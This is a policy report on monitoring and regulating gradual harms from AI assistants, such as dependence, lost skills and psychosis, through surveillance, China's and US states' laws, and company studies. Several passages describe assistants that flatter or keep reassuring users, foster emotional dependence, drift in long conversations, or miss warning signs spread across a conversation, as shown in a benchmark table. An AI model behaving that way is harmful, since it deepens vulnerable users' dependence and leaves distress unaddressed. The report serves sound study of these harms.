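| Professional who reports | Doctor or pharmacist | Usually nobody | Relatives' reports and routine questions from clinicians |

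A report that "ChatGPT" made someone ill is too vague to investigate, because the name covers many models. Reports on biological medicines in the EU should include the brand and batch number, since small differences in manufacture can matter. An AI company could similarly log which model, instructions and memory settings each account had on each day. Anyone reporting a problem would then need to give only the account and the dates.

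A company could also use an update to run an experiment, giving the new version to a randomly chosen half of its users a month early and sending both halves the same questionnaire. With about 1.4 million answers from each half, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 10.1% in the share of respondents reporting a problem. Drug trials are almost never that large. But the experiment could detect only harms that appear within a month, and it would miss any harm that both versions cause equally.

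To learn who the users are, researchers could recruit a panel of volunteers who report their age and health history, answer regular questionnaires and let software record their use of every AI assistant. This would capture total use across companies, and the panel could include people who do not use AI. A panel of 50,000 could track loneliness or confidence well. But only about a dozen members would newly develop psychosis each year, too few to show whether heavy use had raised the risk. People who are unwell or value their privacy may also be less likely to join.

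Dose is the closest parallel between assistants and medicines, and in one respect it is easier to track for assistants. A chat log shows when someone sent each message, whereas a pharmacy's records show only that a patient collected her tablets. Companies can also have AI sort conversations by purpose, as Anthropic did for the study by Sharma and colleagues. However, no company will have a log if someone runs an open model on their own computer.

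For diagnosable illnesses, researchers could ask users to let them link their accounts to their health records. This would be easiest in a country like Denmark, where health registers identify everyone by a personal number, but many people would refuse to connect their chats to their medical files. A less intrusive method starts with the patients. In 1971 doctors in Boston compared eight young women who had a rare vaginal cancer with 32 similar women who did not. The mothers of seven of the eight patients had taken the hormone DES while pregnant, and none of the mothers in the comparison group had.

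Psychiatrists could likewise ask people with a first episode of psychosis, and similar people without one, how they had used chatbots in the months before. The contrast would be much less clear than with DES because many people in both groups would have used chatbots, so the questions would have to cover how often they used them, at what hours and for what. Patients looking for an explanation might also remember their use differently from the other group, though their chat logs could help correct this.

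Dependence on a chatbot and lost skill have no standard diagnosis, so researchers would have to measure them with repeated questionnaires or tests. They would also need to decide in advance how large a change counts as harm. Otherwise, a company and its critics could each judge the same small decline by whatever threshold suited them.

The hardest part of post-market surveillance for AI may be finding someone to report the harm. Doctors fail to report most drug reactions, and AI assistants don't even have a prescriber who could report problems. Users are not always a good substitute, because someone who thinks a chatbot has revealed a great secret is unlikely to report it as harm. Relatives may notice the problem first, so a register should accept their reports.

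Clinicians could also ask every new psychiatric patient about chatbot use, much as they do about alcohol. This would reveal cases that a search of clinical notes misses, as well as patients who used chatbots without apparent harm. Researchers could then begin to calculate how common the harm is among psychiatric patients who use chatbots.

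## Should legal duties depend on how people use AI over time?

Some legal duties should depend on how people use AI over time. This makes sense when the pattern is a specific warning sign, such as a user who keeps talking about suicide after getting crisis advice, and when a mistaken response does little damage. But most existing duties of this kind depend on hours of use, which are a poor guide to harm, and reminders to take a break seem to change behaviour very little. China has the most developed rules, but they don't cover most everyday use of AI as a tool.

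### The parts of a usage-pattern duty

Lawmakers who write a usage-pattern duty have to decide what the company measures, what level triggers the duty, what the company must then do, and which products and users the duty covers. A rule meant for someone like Hailey might cover adults who use general assistants and measure how often a user returns to the same worry. If a user did so ten times in a week, the assistant would have to point out the repetition and suggest talking to a friend or a doctor.

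Changing any of these choices could make the rule useless to her. If it measured session length, her short visits would not trigger it. If the response were a line of small print, she would probably ignore it. If the rule covered only products sold as companions, it would not apply to ChatGPT.

The response should also match the strength of the evidence. A pop-up shown by mistake wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but a mistaken call to her mother could reveal something she had kept private. A law can therefore allow many false alarms if the response is mild, but very few if it is drastic.

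### China's measures on human-like AI

China's internet regulator and four other government bodies issued interim measures on human-like AI services in April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that offer the public sustained emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. The Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 has translated the full text as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

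Article 8 bans providers from indulging users to the point of inducing emotional dependence or addiction and damaging their real relationships. Read literally, this requires a regulator to show both the dependence and the damage, which again raises the problem of proving causation. Article 10 is easier to apply because it concerns the company's aims. It forbids providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service.

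Article 18 bases two duties on how people use AI. If a provider finds that a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must remind them, with a pop-up or something equally prominent, that the replies come from AI. It must also remind every user to watch the time after each two hours of continuous use. Users can dismiss both messages. The measures don't define how long a pause ends a session, so a company could arguably restart the two-hour count after a break of a few minutes.

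In an emergency, when a user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must step in to help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a stricter draft from December 2025, which would have required providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and to have a human take over the conversation when someone clearly raised self-harm. The final text drops the human takeover and requires the dependence pop-up only when a provider "finds" signs of dependence. A company that never looked for such signs might say it found none, although Article 10 also requires it to be able to warn users about over-dependence.

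Minors get more protection. Providers may not offer them virtual partners or relatives, and must get a parent's consent before offering other human-like services to children under 14. Providers must also include a minors' mode with optional time limits.

A provider must assess the safety of its service before launch, after a major technical change, and when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The report goes to the provincial internet regulator and must cover how many people use the service, for how long, and how old they are. These figures could help the regulator calculate rates of harm, but the report is not specifically required to include how many users became dependent or whether the reminders helped them.

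China's fines for breaking its rules on AI companions are trivial for a company like ByteDance. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined about $1,500 to $15,000 where no other law sets a penalty. The maximum rises to about $30,000 if the violation harms someone's life or health. But regulators can also order a company to stop the service, and app stores must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

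*China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) reports that two of China's biggest AI apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, responded to the measures by withdrawing the features that let users build their own companions, tutors and role-playing characters. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June. Qwen's users were to lose their old conversations with these characters, and some users protested. A rule against dependence can therefore hurt people who are already dependent if companies respond by withdrawing the product. When a provider shuts down a service, the measures require only that it announce the shutdown, in advance if possible.

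### What China's measures leave out

The measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, as long as these services involve no sustained emotional interaction. A programmer can therefore use an AI tool for ten hours without a reminder, and so can a pupil who asks for a hint at every step. The measures do not cover most ordinary use of AI as a tool, and they do not address lost skills or biased summaries.

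The condition about emotional interaction matters for general assistants such as ChatGPT. Hailey used it as a work assistant when she needed help with customer emails. Her two years of questions about her relationships might count as sustained emotional interaction, but a regulator would also have to decide whether ChatGPT was imitating a human character.

While the measures were still in draft, Hong Yanqing, a Chinese legal scholar who helps write technical standards, proposed a test for emotional conversations. Singer and Sheehan explain that a conversation would qualify if it met two of three conditions: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, those emotions change its replies, and it writes in a structured, empathetic style. The law would then apply to emotional conversations, whatever the company calls its product. That would suit general assistants well, though a company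 would have to run the test constantly to know when the law applied.

董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the final text's concepts still need clarifying and that its way of identifying vulnerable people is too simple. They would also take mental condition into account. This would matter to someone like Hailey, who is neither a child nor elderly but has an anxiety disorder.

### Companion chatbot laws in the US

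Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii already apply, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. New York and California both passed further laws this autumn.

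All 12 laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. New York's 2025 law requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. California requires companies to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to AI and should take a break. Most of the laws also restrict ways of keeping minors engaged, such as rewarding them with points or discouraging them from asking adults for help.

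Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter New York law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January. It bans a dozen kinds of chatbot behaviour with children, including flattery, encouraging secrecy and claiming to have emotions, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the banned behaviours also include building emotional dependency, and that the law sets up a website for complaints. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. If a court counted each of 1,000 children as a separate violation, the total could reach $25 million, far more than any fine under China's measures.

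New York's new law also covers far more products than China's measures. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes the law's definition, which includes any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in natural language. A tool sold for customer service or for research and technical help is exempt only if it cannot respond on other subjects. A homework assistant that also discusses a pupil's friends would probably have to comply. China's measures would exclude the same assistant unless those discussions became sustained emotional interaction.

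Congress is considering several bills, including the Addictive Design Act and the SAFE BOTS Act. The Addictive Design Act, which Representative Becca Balint introduced in July 2026, would ban addictive chatbot features for young people. These include typing bubbles, avatars, the use of personal information from earlier conversations, and conversations longer than two hours, according to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026). Companies could pay up to $5,000 for each affected minor. The SAFE BOTS Act would require breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use (IAPP, *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate*).

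The table lists nine duties that depend on what a user does, taken from China's measures and the state laws. It leaves out rules about design, such as New York's new bans, and rules that depend only on age.

| Law | What triggers the duty | What the company must do | Can one message trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Every two hours of continuous use | Remind the user of the time | No |
| China | Signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Show prominently that the replies come from AI | No |
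| China | Extreme emotions | Calm the user and encourage them to seek help | Yes |
| China | Clear signs of self-harm, or a serious financial loss | Offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Yes |
| China | A request to leave | End the session promptly | Yes |
| New York (2025) | Every three hours of conversation | Repeat the notice that this is AI | No |
| California | Every three hours of use by a minor | Suggest a break | No |
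| All 12 states | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to crisis services | Yes |
| Colorado, Georgia, Oregon | Repeated or severe signs of crisis | Escalate | If severe |

Four of the nine duties respond to a pattern of use, four can respond to a single message, and the last can do either. But three of the four pattern duties are based only on hours. The fourth, China's requirement for a dependence pop-up, is based on how someone is using the product, but it doesn't define dependence.

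Oregon's escalation rule may be the best model in the table. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information, the provider must intervene further, using steps based on clinical best practice. The pattern is easy to recognise, it suggests the first response failed, and the possible harm is severe enough to justify some false alarms. But the rule would not help users whose problems develop slowly and never reach a crisis.

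### The gambling precedent

Gambling law has gone further in requiring companies to act on how customers behave over time. Since 2022, Britain's Gambling Commission has required online operators to watch for signs of harm. At a minimum, they must monitor how much customers spend and in what pattern, how long they gamble, what they tell staff, and whether they use tools such as deposit limits. Operators must match their response to the risk, for example by sending a message, telephoning the customer, setting a limit or closing the account. If the signs are strong, they must act quickly and stop sending marketing. They must also check whether their interventions work.

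A trial in Norway suggests that personal contact can help. Jonsson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned about 3,000 of the biggest spenders at the state gambling company to a phone call, a letter or no contact. Both the call and the letter included how much the customer had spent. Over 12 weeks, a measure of expected losses fell by 29% in the phone group, 15% in the letter group and 3% in the no-contact group. The difference between the phone and no-contact groups was still present a year later.

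This is good evidence that contact reduces gambling with that company, but some customers may have moved their bets elsewhere. It also covers only one well-run intervention, and operators have sometimes ignored the wider British duty. In 2023 William Hill had to pay £19.2 million for failings that included letting a new customer spend £23,000 in 20 minutes without checks.

AI regulators could copy the range of responses and the requirement to check results, but the measurement will be harder to copy. When a gambler loses his rent money, the operator has an exact record of the harm, because the loss is itself a harm. A chatbot company's record of hours or messages shows only how much someone used the product, not whether it harmed them. A phone call from an AI company may also feel more like surveillance than help to an anxious user.

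### Do reminders and time limits work?

Nobody appears to have published a trial of the two- or three-hour reminders that these laws require for chatbots. The closest evidence comes from other screen-based activities, and it mostly suggests that simple messages have little effect. In a study of 1.6 million sessions on an online slot machine, Auer and Griffiths (2015) examined a pop-up that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games. Only 0.67% of the players who saw a basic version stopped, compared with 1.39% of those who saw a version with more personal information.

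TikTok's prompt for teenagers after 60 minutes of use a day had a similarly small effect. Average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to internal company documents made public through a lawsuit by Kentucky.

Better-timed interruptions have a somewhat larger effect. In *Time2Stop*, Orzikulova, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested a system that used machine learning to choose when to interrupt someone's phone use, explained its choice and learned from the person's feedback. In an eight-week field experiment with 71 people, participants opened the targeted apps about 7% to 9% less often. An app called one sec, which makes people wait before another app opens and then asks whether they still want it, had a larger effect. Grüning and colleagues (2023) followed 280 users, who abandoned the app they were opening 36% of the time. But these people had installed one sec because they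 wanted to use their phones less, which may not be true of people shown a compulsory pop-up.

Hard limits can reduce recorded use. Since 2021 China has allowed minors to play online games only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Tencent reported that minors' share of time spent on its games in China fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% a year later. The real drop may be smaller, because a child who plays on a grandparent's account counts as an adult.

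A looser limit from 2019 allowed minors 90 minutes of play on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed billions of hours of play and found no sign that the limit had reduced heavy gaming, which they defined as more than four hours a day, six days a week. Their data did not include players' ages, so adults' gaming could have hidden a fall among minors. Neither result shows whether children became happier, slept better or did more with their friends, which was the point of limiting their play.

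China's other reminder, which tells dependent users that they are talking to AI, may fail for a different reason, since most of them already know this. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, point out that people can feel strongly about a chatbot even when they fully know it isn't human, and may deliberately set that knowledge aside to enjoy the conversation. They support notices as a cheap measure that may help some users, but think notices alone cannot deal with dependence.

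### Objections to duties based on use

Time is a poor measure of harm, as the earlier attempts to define a dose of AI showed. The heavier users who ended up lonelier in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged at most 28 minutes a day, far below China's two-hour threshold. Conversely, long sessions may be harmless. ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions since August 2025 (Windows Central's *OpenAI's New 'Break Reminders' Aim to Protect Users from ChatGPT Overdependence*). In randyjmontana's *Popups for "can you take a break"*, a user complains that prompts kept appearing as he moved between ChatGPT and his PDFs and slides. This is only one complaint, but it shows how reminders based on time can interrupt ordinary work as if it were compulsive use.

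A better argument for limiting conversation length concerns the software more than the user. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) justifies time and memory limits for children partly by the risk that a chatbot's behaviour drifts in prolonged conversations. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. If so, a company could start a fresh conversation or recheck the model's instructions after a certain number of messages, without having to send the user away.

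Heavy use may also help people, which is a serious objection to caps on use. It is a weaker objection to a duty to respond to specific signs of harm, such as a user saying he has stopped seeing his friends because the chatbot understands him better.

However, specific signs are harder to detect than hours of use, and looking for them means analysing intimate conversations. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At that rate, a service with 20 million weekly users would have 30,000 such users. Suppose a detector finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 24,000 attached users and about 200,000 others, so only about one flag in nine would be right. That accuracy might be acceptable if a flag only prompts a gentle question in the chat, but not if it sends a message to an emergency contact.

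A company can reduce the intrusion by having the assistant check for patterns within a user's own account, then delete the result without showing it to staff. However, this leaves a regulator with little to inspect. Some proposals would also make detection impossible. The Addictive Design Act, for example, treats memory of personal information as an addictive feature, but an assistant without memory cannot detect that someone has asked the same question for the tenth time.

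Adults may also choose to spend their evenings with a chatbot. No law limits how often they can ask a sister for reassurance, and many would resent a company that judged their friendships. This is a strong objection to compulsory limits for adults, but a weak one to notices they can dismiss and a weaker one still to tools they can choose to use. Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* describes optional controls that let Claude users set a daily time for a reminder, or hours when they would rather do something else. Users can always continue past either one. A law could require every large provider to offer such controls, but people with the most serious problems may never switch them on, and someone who is losing touch with reality may be unable to make that choice.

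### Narrower safeguards or better design?

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues for narrower measures. Ambrose works at ITIF, a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies. Ambrose supports crisis referrals, more research, and parental controls over usage time, rewards and flattering language, and also proposes a device setting that identifies child users to apps, so companies would not have to check everyone's age.

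Ambrose opposes time limits set by law because children can evade them with extra accounts, and because they restrict access to speech and so invite First Amendment lawsuits. Ambrose also argues that people would click through compulsory warnings without reading them, as they do with cookie banners. The slot machine and TikTok results fit this criticism well. Ambrose considers "addiction" a medically inaccurate word for chatbot use, and "sycophancy" too vague to ban because users differ on what counts as politeness and what counts as flattery.

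The defence of flattering chatbots is less convincing. Ambrose relies partly on a study in which people preferred sycophantic models even when the models gave bad advice. That preference is also a reason for concern, because the user ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest that popularity is a poor test of whether an assistant serves people well. Parental controls do nothing for adults, including Hailey and Østergaard's patient.

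Fraser and colleagues would put more responsibility on the company. Because many harms develop over a relationship, they want providers to have a general duty of care, which would require them to respond to risks nobody had listed in advance. Such a duty could cover harm that builds up slowly in adults, and it would apply before a user reached any threshold. Changing the design also ranks higher in the hierarchy of controls than a reminder that every user has to obey. The drawback is that a company might not know what the duty required until a court ruled on it. New York's list of banned features is more definite, but ABC News quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum as saying that several of its categories are broad or undefined.

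Lawmakers also have little evidence about which features do harm. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds little proof that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, although it notes an emerging consensus among scholars that engagement-maximising design is a concern. Kirk and colleagues' results on warmth are also a reason not to ban friendly behaviour in general. A ban is easier to defend when the feature has little value to the user, such as a companion's sounding hurt when someone tries to leave or offering rewards for coming back every day. The case for banning typing bubbles or memory is much weaker.

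A design rule can also address patterns of use without monitoring anyone. Before releasing an assistant, a company could test it with simulated users who bring it the same worry every day for several weeks, and check whether it keeps reassuring them or starts encouraging them to tolerate the doubt. This test would not show how real people fare, but it would cover Hailey's kind of use.

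## What should AI providers have to monitor, and who should check them?

Large AI providers should have to follow samples of consenting users for months, measure how they fare and publish the results. People the provider did not choose should check the work. Neither the EU nor California requires this yet. Providers already have most of the tools they would need, but use them mainly to study single conversations or to catch emergencies.

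### What providers can already measure

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic studies the use of Claude without having staff read people's chats. The system, also called Clio, first notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as its length, its language and what the user wanted. It turns the description of what the user wanted into numbers that represent its meaning, then groups conversations with similar numbers. An AI model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary. Clio then sorts possibly thousands of groups into broader categories that analysts can browse on a map. A question about whether an ex-boyfriend will come back might land in a group about breakups, within a larger category on relationships.

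Clio tries to remove private information at four points. The model leaves it out when summarising each conversation and each group of conversations. Clio then discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and a final check deletes group summaries that still reveal something private. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final summaries. Clio also put 94% of nearly 20,000 invented chats into the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a company with 100 million conversations a day could analyse 1% of them for under $500 a day.

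Tamkin and colleagues offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, which is hard to give for summaries written in ordinary language. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker might extract private information from such summaries.

Clio has been less useful for slow harm. Sharma and colleagues used it in their study, but privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, so they could not test whether small distortions compound over time, as they expect. Clio's minimum group size may also hide a new harm that has affected only a few people. Anthropic's published results on Clio leave out business customers, whose staff may be the most likely to lose professional skills.

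Anthropic could adapt the method to analyse accounts instead of conversations. Software could count how often each user returned to the same worry in a month, then report only how many users did so twice, five times or twenty times. This would show whether Hailey's habit is common, but it would require processing months of one person's chats together, which is more intrusive than anything Sharma and colleagues did.

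OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users around that time, so that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, with some people in more than one group.

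To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a warning sign, had outside experts review them, and looked for those signs in real conversations. It warned that conversations with these signs are so rare that small changes in method can alter the figures a lot, and that later figures might not be comparable. OpenAI accepts some false alarms from its detection system to catch more real cases, but its announcement does not include the error rate.

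A weekly figure cannot show whether a problem is lasting or passing. If the same 1.2 million people were heavily attached to ChatGPT all year, that would be a serious sign of chronic dependence. If they were different people each week, about 62 million people would each have been heavily attached for one week. OpenAI could check whether the same accounts appear repeatedly.

OpenAI already connects conversations for another purpose. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later chats. In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The notes cover only those dangers, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. The announcement did not update the earlier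 estimates of distress or attachment.

### When warning signs are spread out

A company's safety scores can overstate how well its assistant protects people. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 raised its compliance with the company's rules from 27% to 92% in difficult mental health conversations. But in many tests, the user's distress is clear from a single message, whereas people often mention their troubles in passing while asking for something else.

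*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) measured how much spreading warning signs through a conversation affects an assistant's response. The researchers worked with three mental health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for everyday help over 21 messages and reveals five warning signs, such as poor sleep, loss of appetite and withdrawal from friends. The researchers either put all five signs in the last message or spread them through the conversation, then compared the assistant's last reply with what two of the support workers expected. Depending on the case, they expected the assistant to gently suggest seeking help or to put the user's safety before the task.

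The table shows how often each model met that standard, across more than 7,400 conversations that also included controls with no warning signs.

| Model | All signs in one message | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers hardly lowered their expectations when the signs were spread out, so the drop isn't explained by subtler signs deserving a weaker response. GPT-5.5's 3% makes its behaviour look worse than it was. The model suggested some kind of support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but the support workers usually wanted something firmer.

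A Claude model graded the replies and Claude models scored highest, which raises the possibility of bias. One of the researchers rechecked 80 replies and agreed closely with the grades, so bias probably does not explain such large gaps. A bigger limitation is that the researchers tested the models in June and July 2026 with reasoning switched off and without the extra safeguards that companies build into their apps. ChatGPT's users may therefore get better responses than the tests suggest. On the other hand, real warning signs may be spread over weeks instead of 21 messages.

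Regulators could easily copy this test because it needs no user data, and anyone who can pay for access to a model can run it without the company's permission. But it cannot replace studies of real users.

### What the law requires now

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, must assess four particular risks, including harmful manipulation. The code defines this as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. The definition mentions influence over several turns of conversation, so a company might assess this risk with an experiment like Kalla's on covert persuasion. An assistant that keeps reassuring an anxious user probably falls outside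 the definition, because nobody is using the assistant strategically. The code also requires companies to monitor their models after release, but not to follow users over time.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, deals with mental health more directly. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* announces that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks from the service, including harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* explains that OpenAI must repeat the assessment every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Independent auditors will check its compliance, and fines can reach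 6% of worldwide revenue.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). In a local election, for example, the duties should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to list the candidates, but may not when the user discusses whom to vote for, according to Stan's *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. Protection for someone like Hailey depends on that argument, because ChatGPT can discuss a breakup without searching the web.

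The DSA also lets approved researchers request a company's data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could ask OpenAI for data on whether people talk to ChatGPT more, or about more personal matters, the longer they have used it, but they could not obtain loneliness scores if nobody had collected them.

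California requires much less. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires companies that run companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027. They must say how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year and how they handle suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports. An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, would have required companies to report how often they had detected suicidal thoughts and how often their chatbots had raised the subject themselves. That version also would have required regular independent audits.

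The law does not ask for the number of users, so nobody could turn the count of referrals into a rate.

| Duty | What the provider must do | Does it cover everyday chats? | Must the provider measure long-term effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Assess manipulation risks and monitor models after release | Yes, for the most capable models of companies that sign | No |
| Digital Services Act | Assess and reduce risks to well-being every year | Uncertain for ChatGPT's chat function | Not expressly, but an assessment could include them |
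| California SB 243 | Report crisis referrals and procedures every year | Only on companion chatbots | No |

### What a fuller duty would contain

*Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) proposes a standard for AI used in health care. A developer would have to explain which values its product should follow, how training instils them and how the company supervises the product after release, with evidence for each. The paper compares this supervision to clinical supervision, in which another professional regularly reviews a therapist's work. For an AI system, that would mean tracking how conversations develop across sessions, looking for growing dependence or avoidance, and having a way to report even subtle harm.

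They would let developers choose their own measures, although a regulator could set minimum expectations. This is a weakness because a company could choose to measure user satisfaction, and people often liked the conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues. A regulator should instead require all developers to measure a few specified outcomes. For a general assistant, these might be users' loneliness, dependence on the assistant and confidence in their own judgment. For a professional tool, they should include how well people work without it. If every company used the same questionnaires and tests, the public could compare products.

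The company would then need to follow people for long enough to see harms build up. It could run a year-long trial with 12,600 volunteers and give a randomly chosen half of them a new safeguard, such as having the assistant point out when they keep asking the same thing. A trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in loneliness between the two groups. Researchers should keep questioning volunteers who stop using the product, because otherwise the results would miss anyone who left after a bad experience. They should also check whether the volunteers use the assistant much as other customers do.

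Companies should repeat the measurements whenever they release a major new model, and agree with the regulator beforehand on a threshold for action. The threshold must allow for chance. A company that measured ten outcomes after each of four releases a year would make 40 comparisons, and about two would look statistically significant even if nothing had changed. A rule might require the company to repeat the study when a result crosses the threshold, and to change the product if the second study confirms the result. Signs that a new model was encouraging suicide would justify acting immediately, without waiting for a second study.

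A small company could not afford a study of this size, yet a small companion app may be riskier than a large general assistant. Small companies could run scripted tests like those of Peart and colleagues and contribute to a shared study. Governments could also pay for studies. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst who advises the US Congress, notes that much of what is known comes from short studies or company disclosures, and suggests that Congress could fund longer studies. Publicly funded researchers would be more independent, but they would still need a company's cooperation to give different users different versions of its product.

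Some campaigners want a broader duty of care. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) asks Congress to require chatbot companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, and to prove they have done so with safety evaluations and published results. Monitoring would strengthen this duty, because a company that had measured a harm could hardly call it unforeseeable. The proposal would not protect adults like Hailey, but the People-First Chatbot Bill, a model law that EPIC helped to write, aims to make chatbots safer for users of all ages.

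Ambrose objects that many chatbot bills rely on vague definitions of harm. Naming specific outcomes and agreeing on thresholds would address much of that criticism. A monitoring duty also avoids the need to prove causation. By contrast, California's SB 1119 defined the harms it covered as those "proximately caused" by a companion chatbot, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

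### Would companies bury bad results?

A company that studies its own product may hide what it finds. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts how DuPont toxicologists noticed around 1961 that low doses of PFAS seemed to enlarge rats' livers. DuPont later found links to birth defects and prostate cancer, but suppressed the evidence while PFAS spread into clothing, food packaging and water.

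A duty to report was not enough to prevent this. Since 1977, US law has required chemical companies to promptly tell the Environmental Protection Agency about evidence of substantial risk. DuPont had evidence in 1981 that one of these chemicals could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby, but the agency did not receive it for about 20 years. In 2005 DuPont settled the agency's claims for $16.5 million, a small sum for a company with annual sales of more than $25 billion.

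Because the agency could not ask for a study it did not know about, AI companies should have to register each required study before it starts, with its outcomes and end date. They should also have to publish the results by a deadline, whatever they show. Approved researchers should be able to reanalyse the data. Fines should depend on the company's revenue, as they do under the EU's Digital Services Act.

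AI companies have sometimes published unwelcome results voluntarily. OpenAI worked with MIT to study users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT and published the finding that the heaviest users fared worst. It had never studied such attachment before, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Anthropic published the study by Sharma and colleagues. These examples are encouraging, but outsiders cannot know what other results the companies have kept private.

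### Who should hold the records?

Monitoring also creates intimate records that somebody may later sell or steal. When Character.AI went bankrupt, 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' chats. In December 2026 the company said user data would move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Adults who had confided in a character would then have their conversations held by a company they never chose. Those records would be even more revealing if they included a year of answers to questionnaires about loneliness.

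Companies could avoid keeping much of this material, for example by saving only a monthly count of repeated worries. A university or public body could hold the questionnaire answers under code numbers, so that the answers never became company assets. Lawmakers could also forbid the sale of monitoring data in a bankruptcy. A US court can now appoint an ombudsman to advise it when a sale of personal data would breach the company's privacy policy, but the court can still approve the sale.

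Users who later want to sue may need their chats, so they should be able to download them before the company deletes them.

### Would companies stop looking?

A law that makes companies report what they find rewards those that find little. Under SB 243, a company whose software misses most suicidal messages will report fewer crisis referrals than one whose software catches most of them, and may look safer. Plaintiffs can also use a company's internal research against it in court. In 2021 a former Facebook employee leaked the company's studies of Instagram's effects on teenagers, and states later cited internal research when they sued the company. Another company might decide it is safer not to do such studies.

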